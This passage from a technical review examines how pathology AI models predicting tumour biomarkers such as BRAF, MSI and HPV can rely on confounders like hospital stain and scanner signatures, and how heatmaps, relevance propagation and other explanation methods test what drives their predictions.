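Dawood and colleagues argue that models will need to learn causal relationships to make unconfounded predictions. Researchers would start with a diagram of what causes what. For BRAF, one path leads from the mutation through the silencing of MLH1 to MSI and immune-rich tissue, and another might lead directly to features such as tumour budding. To estimate the direct effect, researchers would compare the tissue of mutated and unmutated tumours with the same MSI status, then average the differences across the two MSI statuses.

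The answer is reliable only if the diagram is correct. If researchers left out the silencing of other genes, they could mistake its effects for those of BRAF. Adjusting for MSI also removes any effect that BRAF has through MSI, and the same problem arises with grade and TP53.

More slides of the same kind won't show which causal diagram is right, because different causes can produce the same correlations. Experiments that switch a mutation on in otherwise identical tissue would provide better evidence. But a model that used only the mutation's own effects might be less accurate on average than one that used every available correlation, and if the mutation has no visible effect of its own, no training method can enable a model to detect it directly from the slide.

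### When a correlated cue is good enough

A hospital may not need to know why a prediction works to use it in deciding whom to sequence first. In the 1,000-tumour example, sequencing the 150 tumours with an MSI-like appearance would find 60 BRAF mutations, while sequencing 150 at random would find about 17. Dawood and colleagues accept the cautious use of current models for this kind of triage. The University of Warwick adds two other uses, research and screening candidates for drug development.

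This defence is reasonable as long as the correlation holds and a laboratory test follows. It is stronger when the confused biomarkers call for similar treatment. For example, the MSI model misclassified most POLE-mutated tumours as MSI, but those tumours often respond to immunotherapy, as MSI tumours do.

The defence is weaker for BRAF. A hospital that already tests every colorectal tumour for MSI would get the same enrichment from the MSI result, without a slide model. All 51 missed patients have tumours without MSI, so they are unlikely to benefit from immunotherapy and have more to lose if nobody finds their BRAF mutation. A hospital that relied on the cue would need to keep sequencing some low-scoring tumours to measure how many mutations it was missing and to notice if the correlation weakened.

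## Confounding by hospital, stain, scanner and patient group

A model that predicts BRAF mutations by recognising MSI is at least using a feature of the tumour. Models can also rely on how a laboratory prepared and scanned the slide, which is unrelated to the patient's disease.

### How a slide carries its origin

Every step between the operation and the digital image leaves traces. Laboratories use different fixation methods and dyes, stain for different lengths of time, and cut sections of different thickness. A thicker section holds more dye and more overlapping nuclei. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* that a scanner's optics affect sharpness, its light source affects contrast, and the manufacturer's software compresses the image in its own way. Together, these differences form a site signature, which can reveal the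 hospital a slide came from.

A site signature becomes a shortcut when the biomarker is more common at some hospitals than at others. Suppose researchers train a model on 1,000 patients from two hospitals:

| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Hospital B | 50 | 450 | 500 |

A model that detects only the stain could give every patient at hospital A a score of 0.40 and every patient at hospital B a score of 0.10. With a threshold between those scores, its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity 60%, so its AUROC is 0.70. It would perform equally well on held-out patients from the same hospitals. But its AUROC is 0.50 within either hospital, and would also be about 0.50 at a new hospital with one laboratory and one scanner. Across two new hospitals, one with an A-like stain and 10% prevalence and the other with a B-like stain and 40% prevalence,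 its AUROC would be 0.30.

This kind of confounding is worse than the biological kind because a model that relies on it is useless even for prescreening. A model that recognises MSI can still help a new hospital find BRAF mutations, since the two occur together in tumours everywhere. If a new hospital could sequence only 100 of its 500 patients, a model that recognised the stain would choose them no better than random selection. Even at A and B, its scores reflect only each hospital's prevalence, which the laboratories could look up in their own records.

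External validation usually exposes a model that relies on the stain, unlike one that relies on MSI.

### Site signatures in TCGA

In 2021 Howard and colleagues used slides from more than 3,000 TCGA patients with six types of cancer to train a network for each cancer to identify the hospital that had submitted a slide. The average AUROC ranged from 0.964 in squamous lung cancer to 0.998 in clear cell kidney cancer. A network that used only the patients' clinical characteristics averaged 0.623, so differences between the hospitals' patients probably explain little of the slide networks' accuracy.

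Analysing each cancer separately was important. *Biased data, biased AI* reports that features from one network identified the submitting institution with over 86% accuracy across 8,579 TCGA slides from more than 140 institutions. However, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that each TCGA site code stands for one combination of hospital and cancer type. Because the test pooled cancer types, recognising the cancer probably made the institution easier to identify.

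Howard and colleagues then tried several forms of stain normalisation, the colour adjustment that many pipelines apply to tiles. The networks still identified the hospital with an average AUROC above 0.85 for every cancer and normalisation method. Normalisation reduced some differences in average colour but barely changed those in texture, meaning how the brightness of neighbouring pixels varies together. Texture is hard to standardise because it also carries information about the tumour.

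They compared two ways of splitting the data to find out how much accuracy depended on the hospital. In ordinary cross-validation, patients from one hospital can appear in both the training and the test set. In preserved-site cross-validation, each hospital's patients stay in one part of the data, so the model is always tested on hospitals it has not seen. An optimisation program groups the hospitals so that each part has a similar share of positive patients.

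The researchers tried this on 58 targets, including mutations, survival and patient characteristics. Holding out whole hospitals lowered the AUROC by 0.069 on average, and by as much as 0.291. Of the 56 targets that the models could predict with an ordinary split, 20 were no longer detectable. These are some of the larger losses:

| Target | Cancer | AUROC, ordinary split | AUROC, whole hospitals held out |
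|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| RHOA mutation | Head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| RNF43 mutation | Colorectal | 0.688 | 0.494 |
| ALK fusion | Lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |
| PIK3R1 mutation | Squamous lung cancer | 0.614 | 0.386 |

AUROCs below 0.5 would be expected if the link between stain and biomarker was reversed in the held-out hospitals, but they could also result from a small number of positive patients. Predictions of MSI and BRAF in colorectal cancer and of TP53 in breast cancer held up well.

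A large drop doesn't prove that the slides contain no signal. When most of the positive patients come from one hospital, holding it out also removes most of the positive examples the model could learn from. Howard and colleagues' program could not balance the groups well for seven of the 58 targets, all in colorectal cancer, where few hospitals supplied slides. RNF43 may have been one of the seven. Gustav and colleagues' colorectal model predicted RNF43 mutations well in external cohorts, probably by recognising MSI.

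### Whether foundation models group tiles by tissue or by hospital

A site signature can enter a biomarker prediction through the encoder's tile vectors. Researchers have tested this by checking which tiles have similar vectors. If the vectors mainly reflect biology, a tumour tile's nearest neighbours should be other tumour tiles, whichever hospital they came from.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, took 2,000 TCGA tiles covering five cancers and five medical centres. For each tile they found the 50 nearest neighbours and calculated:

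robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

Of the ten foundation models tested, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. A simple classifier using Phikon-v2's vectors identified the centre with 99% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%. When a nearest-neighbour classifier using the same vectors chose the wrong cancer type, the closest tile of that type came from the same centre as the misclassified tile more than 95% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

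A neighbour with the same cancer and the same centre counts on both sides of that ratio, although it can't show which of the two brought the tiles together. PathoROB, a larger public test from the Berlin institute BIFOLD, the company Aignostics and their partners, leaves such neighbours out. It uses the formula:

robustness index = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours with the same tissue class from another hospital, and OS is the number with another tissue class from the same hospital. Suppose a tumour tile from hospital A has 11 nearest neighbours: six tumour tiles from A, three tumour tiles from B, one normal tile from A and one normal tile from B. SO is 3 (the tumour tiles from B) and OS is 1 (the normal tile from A), so the score is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. The other seven neighbours don't count. The published score sums SO and OS over all tiles before dividing.

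PathoROB covers about 100,000 tiles from 34 medical centres. Simple classifiers identified the hospital with 88 to 98% accuracy from the vectors of 20 foundation models. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports robustness scores from 0.463 to 0.877. BIFOLD describes a model that labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal with high confidence because the tile came from a hospital the model associated with healthy tissue.

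Grisi and colleagues found a weakness in the new index. In a lymph node collection, between 54% and 90% of tiles had no SO or OS neighbours among their nearest 11, so those tiles didn't count, and which ones dropped out depended on the encoder. They proposed searching further, to the five nearest tiles of each type, and comparing the average distances:

margin = (distance to OS tiles − distance to SO tiles) / (distance to OS tiles + distance to SO tiles)

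A positive margin means that tissue matters more than hospital in that part of the encoder's map, and a negative one means the opposite. The table compares the measures for six encoders, and its last three columns come from Grisi and colleagues' lymph node tiles.

| Encoder | de Jong index | PathoROB index | Median margin | Tiles with a zero or negative margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 1.2 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 12.9% |
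| Virchow | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 22.1% |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 37.0% |
| UNI | 0.88 | 0.11 | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 0.01 | −0.20 | 90.5% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 0.02 | −0.21 | 93.2% |

The measures rank these encoders in nearly the same order, although the measures differ in design and use different tissues. Even Virchow2 places about one tile in eight closer to different tissue from the same hospital than to matching tissue from another hospital.

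Grisi and colleagues also deliberately linked hospital to diagnosis in the training data. Encoders with higher margins then lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 across three collections. The PathoROB index predicted the losses about equally well, so its missing tiles seem to matter little for comparing encoders. At hospitals absent from training, the margin's correlations were lower, from 0.64 to 0.85. All of these tests used visible differences, such as tumour versus normal tissue. They show which encoders are more prone to shortcuts, but not how much any particular mutation model relies on one.

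### The same slide on two scanners

A model's scores can change when a hospital replaces its scanner. Tempus, a US diagnostics company, measured this for its own lung cancer model, which predicts alterations in seven genes, including EGFR and ALK. *Validation of H&E-based Laboratory Development Test Predicting Molecular Alterations* (Ingale, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares scores from repeated scans of the same slides. The root mean square error was 0.047 to 0.064 for repeat scans on one scanner and 0.096 to 0.148 between different scanners. This error is the typical size of the difference between two scores, with large differences counting for more.

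Differences between scanners were therefore about twice as large as the ordinary variation between scans. If scores run from 0 to 1, a patient could easily score 0.45 on one scanner and 0.55 on another, which would change the result at a threshold of 0.5. The model's average AUROC was only 0.75, so many patients may be close to any useful threshold.

This problem can occur without any change in AUROC. If a new scanner adds 0.10 to every patient's score, the AUROC stays the same but more patients cross the threshold. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found roughly this pattern when they scanned 384 breast cancer slides on five scanners and predicted grade and receptor status using 14 encoders. AUROCs mostly stayed similar across scanners, but the predicted probabilities shifted, so a threshold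 chosen on one scanner would not suit another.

Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models for computational pathology*, measured how often the final classification changed between images of the same patient's tumour. They used two sections from each of 2,875 patients with colorectal cancer. A British laboratory stained and scanned one section, 4 micrometres thick. A Norwegian laboratory stained the other, 5 micrometres thick, and scanned it on five scanners. Models that classified patients by expected survival gave the same classification for both images in a pair in 75% to 91% of patients, depending on the encoder. Some of the disagreement could reflect real differences in the tissue, because two sections of a tumour are never identical. Agreement could also be higher or lower for models that predict a biomarker instead of survival.

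Carloni and colleagues at the company Lunit scanned 323 lung cancer specimens on six scanners and predicted EGFR mutation status with five encoders. The standard deviation of a patient's scores across scanners averaged 32% to 45% of the size of that patient's mean score. These percentages are calculated from the model's raw scores, before conversion to probabilities. A raw score near zero corresponds to a probability near 50%, and dividing by a mean close to zero exaggerates the variation. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing methods than for judging how many patients would get a different result on another scanner.

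### Ancestry, sex and age

Hospitals serve different populations, so a model that relies on the hospital can be less accurate for one group of patients even if it detects nothing about the group itself. In the example of hospitals A and B, with a threshold of 0.25, the model classifies everyone at A as positive and everyone at B as negative. Suppose the 1,000 patients belong to two ancestry groups of 500, that 400 of the first group attend A and 400 of the second attend B, and that prevalence depends only on the hospital. The first group has 170 positive patients, of whom the model identifies 160, a sensitivity of 94%. The second has 80, of whom it identifies 40, a sensitivity of 50%.

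Howard and colleagues' results suggest that models can infer a patient's ancestry from the hospital's signature. Their models' predictions of genetic ancestry in breast cancer fell to chance level when they held out whole hospitals. The University of Chicago was the only hospital in the breast cancer collection where most patients had African ancestry. Models trained with an ordinary split wrongly assigned African ancestry to its patients more often than models that had never seen its slides. That comparison included only three patients of European ancestry, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't reliably measure it. It also tested only ancestry prediction, so it doesn't show that biomarker predictions are less accurate for either group.

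Kather and colleagues' stomach cancer model was less accurate when they tested it in Japan. This is the closest thing to direct evidence of confounding in biomarker prediction, but ancestry, the usual form of the disease and the laboratory all changed at once, so the result can't show which caused the drop.

Real biological differences could also cause unequal accuracy. Breast cancers in African American women are more often high-grade and negative for hormone receptors and HER2, so a model that uses grade as a cue could make different errors in these patients. Faa, Coghe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for the Detection of Microsatellite Instability from Whole-Slide Imaging*, note that MSI in colorectal cancer is more common in women and older patients. Popa and colleagues report that up to 20% of stage II colorectal cancers have MSI, a far higher share than among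 metastatic ones. A hospital that mainly operates on early cancers will therefore see MSI in a larger share of its colorectal cancers than a referral centre for advanced disease, even if both use the same stain and scanner.

Carloni and colleagues report that Hamamatsu scanners dominate in Asia, while Leica and Philips scanners lead in America. A model developed on slides scanned in America might therefore perform worse for most patients in Asia purely because the scanners differ.

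Studies can check for these gaps by reporting sensitivity and specificity for each group, but each group needs enough positive patients. Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 35 positive patients per group, or 350 patients per group at 10% prevalence. The overall AUROC of a mixed cohort can't replace these figures, because a small group has little influence on it.

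### How much the remedies help

Splitting the data by hospital makes the reported accuracy more realistic but doesn't change what the model learns from the training hospitals. It is still the easiest safeguard because it needs no new slides.

Colour augmentation randomly alters the colours of training images, so a particular tint becomes a less reliable cue. In Howard and colleagues' experiments, about 36% of predictable targets became undetectable at held-out hospitals without stain normalisation or augmentation, compared with 18% to 27% with them. This is a worthwhile improvement, but many targets still lost accuracy. PANDA-PLUS-Bench reports that even combining stain normalisation with a correction of the encoder's vectors did not eliminate the drop in performance between centres.

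In adversarial training, a second network is trained to identify the hospital from the main network's internal features, while the main network is trained to make this difficult. The method generally needs hospital labels and has to be repeated for each prediction task. If the biomarker and the hospital are closely linked, removing information about the hospital can also remove information about the biomarker. For this reason, de Jong and colleagues doubt that a hospital's influence can be removed afterwards without bias.

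Recent work provides better measurements of a related method, which uses matched scans of the same slide. Both scans show the same tissue, so any difference between them must be technical, and researchers can train a model to ignore it without biomarker labels. Carloni and colleagues did this for EGFR. Variation between scanners fell by 8% to 69%, depending on the encoder, and AUROC rose by 0.01 to 0.03.

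Henriksen and colleagues penalised their models for giving matched scans different final scores and for representing the same piece of tissue differently. Agreement between matched scans on survival predictions rose above 93% for six of the eight encoders. In a second task, predicting whether early colorectal cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, agreement rose from 80% to 97% when the model used the Virchow2 encoder. AUROC in that task also rose, from 0.63 to 0.73. This matters because a model that gave every patient the same score would have perfect agreement but no predictive value. Accuracy fell when the penalty was too strong.

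Other researchers have applied the idea to the encoders themselves, so that every model built on them can benefit. *Contrastive fine-tuning* used a public set of 91 whole-slide images, made by staining tissue with 13 protocols and scanning it on seven scanners. The average PathoROB index rose for all seven encoders, from 0.470 to 0.836 for Phikon-v2 and from 0.861 to 0.909 for Virchow2. The researchers chose the final version of each encoder by its PathoROB score, which probably inflates these figures slightly. Average AUROC on 38 CPTAC tasks also improved for every encoder, though calibration got worse for several. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* reports a similar average gain for ten encoders, from 0.72 to 0.87.

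The benefit of larger and more varied training collections is less clear. In the PathoROB results, encoders trained on more slides tended to be more robust, with a correlation of 0.69, but Thiringer and colleagues found no simple relationship between the amount of training data and robustness to scanners. Variety may matter more than quantity. In Carloni and colleagues' experiments, adding scanners to the matched training set improved agreement up to five scanners, but two scanners from the same manufacturer added little.

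Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from pooling slides. Swarm learning removes the need to pool them by training a model at each hospital and sharing only the learned parameters. Popa and colleagues cite a study in which models trained this way predicted MSI and BRAF mutations about as well as models trained on pooled data, and better than many models trained at a single site.

Extra hospitals make a shortcut less useful only if they weaken the link between the slide's appearance and the biomarker. Suppose 40% of hospital A's 500 patients are positive, and the researchers add 500 patients from a third hospital whose slides look like those from A. If 40% of the new patients are positive, the stain predicts the biomarker as well as before. If 10% are positive, the share of positives among slides with that stain falls from 40% to 25%, and recognising the stain helps the model less.

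## What heatmaps and other explanation methods reveal

Testing a model at new hospitals can show that it relied on a shortcut, but not what the shortcut was. To identify it, researchers often draw a heatmap, a copy of the slide that colours each tile by its estimated influence on the prediction. They also use heatmaps to check that a model relies on tissue plausibly related to the biomarker, and sometimes to look for signs of the biomarker that pathologists have missed. These uses assume that the heatmap correctly shows which tiles influenced the prediction, which few studies have tested. A pathologist who expects immune cells to matter may also accept a heatmap too readily because it highlights them.

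### Attention weights and evidence

Most heatmaps show attention weights (how much each tile contributes to the slide vector), because the model calculates them anyway. The weights are never negative, so a tile that counts strongly against the biomarker can look the same as one that counts for it.

The invented slide with three tiles, which had an overall score of 0.71, shows the problem. Applying the prediction head's multipliers, 3 and −2, to each tile's vector, and then the tile's attention weight, gives its contribution:

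| Tile | Attention weight | Contribution | Score if the slide had only this tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | +1.7 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.24 | −0.24 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.31 |

An attention heatmap would show tile B as the second most important, but not that it lowered the slide's score. Removing tile B raises the score to 0.84, while removing tile A lowers it to 0.21.

### Three alternatives to attention

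Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the model's output and works backwards. At each layer, it divides the relevance of every unit among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

rᵢ = Σⱼ (qᵢⱼ / Σₖ qₖⱼ) × rⱼ

Here rⱼ is the relevance of unit j in the later layer, and qᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j. The method passes on all the relevance it receives, so the tile scores add up to the output. A positive score is evidence for the biomarker and a negative one is evidence against it. On the three-tile slide, the method gives the contributions in the table, apart from the 0.5 that the prediction head subtracts.

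Integrated gradients starts with an uninformative input, such as tile vectors of all zeros, and gradually changes it into the real one. At each step, it measures how sensitive the output is to each number in the vectors. A number's score is this sensitivity, averaged over the steps, multiplied by the number's total change. A tile's score is the sum of its numbers' scores.

The last column of the table comes from the single-tile method, which runs the model on each tile as if it were the whole slide. This method works with any model but needs one run per tile, and many slides have more than 10,000 tiles. It also ignores context, since a tile gets the same score whatever surrounds it.

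Scoring each tile on its own ignores context, which can make the results useless. In 2024, Hense and colleagues adapted relevance propagation to multiple-instance learning and applied it to an HPV-positive slide that their model had classified as negative. The slide's score was close to 0, yet every tile scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on its own. Only relevance propagation explained the negative prediction, by separating the evidence for infection at the tumour's border from the stronger evidence against it inside the tumour. On another slide, it marked mucous glands, which have no link to HPV, as evidence against infection, but the attention heatmap did not.

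### Removing tiles to test a heatmap

Nobody knows the correct heatmap for a real slide, but researchers can test whether a heatmap predicts the model's behaviour. In patch flipping, they remove tiles in order of the importance the heatmap assigns them and rerun the model after each step. If the heatmap is right, removing the most important tiles first should change the prediction quickly.

Hense and colleagues did this with two biomarkers, using TCGA slides. The HPV task had 433 slides, 43 of them positive, and the TP53 task had 529 slides of lung adenocarcinoma, 263 of them mutated. The table shows the average prediction score as they removed tiles from correctly classified slides, so a lower average means a better heatmap.

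| Order of removal | HPV, attention model | HPV, transformer | TP53, attention model | TP53, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Attention | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Single tile | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| *AUROC of the model* | *0.88* | *0.88* | *0.71* | *0.75* |

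For HPV, attention was barely better than a random order. Integrated gradients did well on the attention models and failed completely on the transformers.

In March 2026 Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, from the same Berlin group, published a much larger comparison. They tested six explanation methods on 60 combinations of ten datasets, three kinds of aggregator (attention, transformer and Mamba) and two encoders. Two of the six methods were simpler ways of using gradients. The tasks included predicting HPV, TP53, homologous recombination deficiency and survival.

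To score a heatmap, the researchers divided each slide's tiles into 100 groups by importance and removed the groups twice, once starting with the most important and once with the least. The score was the average gap between the two curves of model output. On the three-tile slide, removing tiles from the top of the attention ranking gives outputs of 0.21, 0.31 and 0.38, the last being the output for an empty slide. Removing them from the bottom gives 0.74, 0.88 and 0.38, so the average gap is 0.37. Ranking the tiles by their contributions instead widens the gap to 0.44, because B is then the first tile removed from the bottom.

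In almost all settings, attention heatmaps did not accurately show what drove the model's predictions, and in several they were little better than random. When six explanation methods and a random heatmap were ranked from 1 (best) to 7, the single-tile method had an average rank of 1.8, relevance propagation 2.1 and integrated gradients 2.8. The other three methods averaged between 4.4 and 5.9. Relevance propagation was best for transformers, and the single-tile method was best for the other two aggregators. Attention did somewhat better on classification tasks, which include most biomarker predictions, than on other tasks.

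The researchers developed the MIL version of relevance propagation themselves, but a rival method came first overall, so bias towards their own work is unlikely to explain the result. *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (Sun, van Midden and colleagues, 2025) also states that attention does not faithfully capture how a model decides, though it proposes its own alternative.

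Patch flipping has weaknesses too. A slide that has lost all its tumour tiles may be unlike anything in the training data, so the model's output for it may mean little. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues argue that removing tiles is harmless because MIL models already handle slides of different sizes, but that argument doesn't address the loss of a whole tissue type. The test also checks only how a heatmap ranks the tiles. A heatmap could rank them perfectly and still exaggerate how much each one matters, or miss an effect that depends on two kinds of tissue occurring together.

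A second experiment compared heatmaps with spatial transcriptomics, which measures gene activity at many points across a tissue section. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues divided four breast cancer slides into small regions and trained a model to predict only a gene's total activity in each region. They then checked whether the model's heatmaps matched the measurements within each region.

For the gene FASN, the three better methods had correlations of 0.54 to 0.78 with the measurements on three of the four slides. For ERBB2, which encodes HER2, the correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.64. Attention was consistently worse for both genes. The test was small, with only four slides and two genes, which were chosen partly because a model could predict them. It is still stronger evidence than a pathologist's impression, because the measurements did not come from the model.

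### How one model recognised HPV

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues then studied a transformer that predicted HPV status with an AUROC of 0.90 on TCGA slides, of which 42 were HPV-positive and 370 negative. On each positive slide, they selected the 10% of tiles that relevance propagation scored highest as evidence for the virus. One program divided the slide into tumour, border and surrounding tissue, and another classified the cells as cancer, immune, connective or other types. These outputs let the researchers describe the selected tiles numerically and group similar slides.

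On average, 51% of the cells in these tiles were cancer cells inside the tumour and 18% were immune cells inside the tumour. Behind the averages were four groups of slides and one outlier:

- In the first group, immune cells inside the tumour made up 44% of the cells. This is a well-known sign of HPV.
- In the second, many of the cells were immune cells outside the tumour, and every slide came from the tonsil.
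- In the third, 74% were cancer cells inside the tumour and only 11% were immune cells there.
- In the fourth, none of these features stood out.

The second group is the most worrying because, as Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues suggest, the model may have recognised the tonsil instead of the infection. Such confounding would be expected in TCGA, which mixes tumour sites, and the AUROC of 0.90 would not reveal it.

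In five slides from the third group, a pathologist found no typical signs of HPV. The tumours had keratin and few or no lymphocytes, as HPV-negative tumours often do. The researchers suggest that the model may have found a pattern that the pathologist did not recognise. The model may also have relied on the stain, which colours all the tissue, including cancer cells, and is not measured by cell counts. An easy first check would be whether the five slides came from hospitals that supplied many HPV-positive cases.

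The four groups may not reflect four separate strategies. Tonsil slides contain many lymphocytes outside the tumour, so lymphocytes are likely to be common in any selection of tiles from them. A model that always used both lymphocytes and small dark cancer cells as evidence could produce several of these groups just because the slides differ. Comparing the selected tiles with the rest of the same slide would help to show whether a feature is common because the model selects for it or because the slide contains a lot of it.

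### Rules and transplanted tiles

Heatmaps score tiles one by one, but a model may respond to combinations of tissue types. *Symb-xMIL* (Luo, Hense and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by sorting a slide's tiles into tissue types and running the model on every combination of types, including the empty one. It then compares the outputs with those expected under simple rules. Under the rule "A and B", for example, the output should be high only when both types are present. The rule whose predictions correlate best with the model's outputs becomes the explanation.

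One test of the method used a model that detects breast cancer in lymph nodes with an AUROC of 0.995. For the largest group of tumour slides, the best rule was the expected one, that either pure tumour tiles or mixed tiles were enough for a positive call. But in another group, normal tissue also counted as evidence of cancer.

Luo and colleagues tested this directly by inserting normal tiles from the suspicious slides into matched slides without cancer, controlling for differences in how the slides were produced. The model's prediction changed to positive in 21 of 25 cases. This is much better evidence than a heatmap because it shows that the inserted tiles were enough to change the prediction, although it doesn't identify what was in them. The researchers suspect a shortcut, but the tiles could also contain a few cancer cells that the annotators missed, or normal tissue that a nearby tumour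 had altered.

Luo and colleagues' HPV results are weaker. They grouped head and neck cancers by the rules that best described the model's behaviour, then called groups with many HPV-positive cases "HPV-like". This division separated patients by survival slightly better than HPV status did (p = 0.04 versus 0.06), but about 9% of random divisions with the same numbers of HPV-positive and HPV-negative patients did as well. The HPV-positive patients outside the HPV-like groups were also significantly older, which could explain worse survival even if their tumours were no different. Luo and colleagues present the finding as a hypothesis.

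### Descriptions in words

A heatmap shows where the evidence for a prediction is, but a pathologist has to identify the feature there. Some methods also try to name the feature. Qin and colleagues, for example, reduce an attention-based HPV model to ten interpretable concepts and report consistent results in two TCGA collections and one from CPTAC. The CPTAC patients were all HPV-negative, so that collection can't show whether the concepts distinguish infected tumours from uninfected ones.

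*Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues, September 2026) introduced SCOPE, which writes a description of what a model associates with a biomarker. It depends on an encoder that represents images and text as vectors in the same space, so a picture of mucus and the word "mucin" should have similar vectors. The researchers collected 989 terms from captions of pathology teaching videos. SCOPE expresses each slide vector as a combination of about 25 of these terms and calculates how much each one raises or lowers the prediction. A language model then turns the results for all the slides into a short paragraph.

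Lazard and colleagues checked SCOPE's paragraphs against pathologists' descriptions of 11 tumour classes whose appearance is well known. They used an F1 score, which combines the share of SCOPE's statements that were correct with the share of the known features that it found. The average was 0.50, compared with 0.09 for randomly chosen terms. Colorectal cancer with MSI scored 0.43, and its description correctly mentioned mucus and immune cells inside the tumour.

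An F1 of 0.50 still means many errors. The most common was naming a feature that does not belong in the organ. F1 also depended heavily on the encoder, falling to 0.27 and 0.22 with two others. The models using those encoders still classified slides well, so accurate classification does not guarantee accurate descriptions.

SCOPE described HPV-positive tumours as having small, dark, tightly packed cells and dense lymphocytes, which matches what pathologists know. Its description of HPV-negative tumours correctly included keratin, but also included a cell change that HPV causes.

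### Small-intestinal tissue in a colorectal prediction

Lazard and colleagues also applied SCOPE to 26 tasks, most of them molecular, without checking the results against known descriptions. One model predicted APC mutations in colorectal cancer with an AUROC of 0.797. The description of the mutated class is odd for a mutation in a tumour of the large bowel. It begins with the lining of the small intestine, including finger-like villi and Paneth cells (which release antimicrobial proteins), and then mentions muscle, fat and occasional bacteria.

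One possible explanation is how the tissue was sampled. A surgeon who removes a tumour near the start of the colon usually takes the end of the small intestine too, and a slide may include some of it. Muscle and fat are normal parts of the bowel wall. If slides of APC-mutated tumours happened to include more of these tissues, a model could use them to predict the mutation. Sampling may also explain the description of TP53-mutated colorectal cancers, which lists fat first.

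This description may still have some biological basis. Loss of APC activates a growth pathway that also helps Paneth cells to develop, so some mutated tumours could contain similar cells. The encoder might also represent well-formed tumour glands much like normal bowel lining. SCOPE produced similar words, including villi and Paneth cells, for colorectal cancers outside CMS4, a subtype rich in connective tissue, which suggests that it describes gland-forming bowel tissue in general this way. APC mutations are less common in tumours with MSI, which often have poorly formed glands. The model could therefore be predicting APC mutations partly by recognising tumours without MSI.

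The description alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but the researchers could start by running the model on tumour tiles only. If the AUROC fell close to 0.5, the model had depended on the surrounding tissue. If it stayed near 0.80, pathologists who did not know the APC results could look for Paneth cells inside the tumours. Comparing only tumours without MSI, from the same part of the bowel, would test the remaining explanation.

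### Artificial images

Slideflow, software by Dolezal and colleagues, includes another approach, which generates artificial tiles. One network learns to produce the tiles while a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. The first network is also given a class, such as HPV-positive or HPV-negative, and learns to produce tiles typical of that class. Researchers can then change an artificial tile gradually from one class to the other and see how the tissue's appearance changes. They can also run the HPV model on these tiles to check that its score changes as well.

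Generated images can show differences that have no single location, such as tissue arrangement or stain colour. But the generator learns how the two sets of training tiles differ, whatever the cause. If the HPV-positive tiles came mostly from tonsils, or from one hospital, the artificial ones would show that too.

People also have to agree on what an artificial image shows. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (Gustav, Wolf and colleagues, 2026), four pathologists identified nine types of colorectal tissue in real images and then in images generated to maximise a model's response. Their agreement fell from a kappa of 0.75 on the real images to 0.31 on the artificial ones. Slideflow uses a different technique, so its images may be easier to interpret, but a single pathologist's interpretation would be weak evidence for either kind.

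### From a faithful explanation to a cause

A heatmap can be faithful to the model and still highlight a feature that the biomarker did not cause. If a model that predicts HPV status relies on tonsil tissue, a correct heatmap will mark tonsil tissue. Patch flipping will confirm the heatmap, because removing those patches changes the prediction.

A transplant experiment could show whether the tonsil group depends on the infection or the site. Researchers would take HPV-positive tonsil slides and replace the tissue around the tumour with equivalent tissue from HPV-negative tonsil cancers at the same hospital. The model's score should stay about the same if it had been recognising the tonsil, and fall if it had been responding to an immune reaction to the virus. Researchers would need several donors for each slide, because immune reactions vary between patients for many reasons.

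Even a clear result would not show whether the virus caused the reaction. To show that, researchers have to change only the biomarker. For TP53, they could grow organoids (small pieces of tissue cultured from a patient's tumour), disable the gene in half of them and embed both halves in one paraffin block. Both halves would then come from the same patient and be stained and scanned together. If the feature in the heatmap appeared only in the edited half, and the model's score rose with it, the mutation would be the likely cause. For HPV, researchers could switch off the viral genes E6 and E7 in infected tumour cells.

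Organoids usually lack immune cells, so testing the immune-related cues would require animals or cultures with added immune cells. The TP53 experiment would need to run for many cell divisions, because an early slide might show no difference even if the mutation eventually changes the tissue.

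## Clinical use: choosing whom to test and replacing the test

A hospital can use a prediction without knowing exactly which tissue feature produced it, as long as it knows what a mistake would do to the patient. That depends on what the hospital uses the score to decide:

| Use | What the score decides | Cost of missing a positive patient | Cost of a false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering the queue | Who gets the laboratory test first | The patient waits longer | Another patient waits longer |
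| Ruling out | Who goes without the test | The patient may never get the matching drug | An unnecessary test |
| Ruling in | Who starts treatment without a test | The patient still gets the test | The wrong drug |
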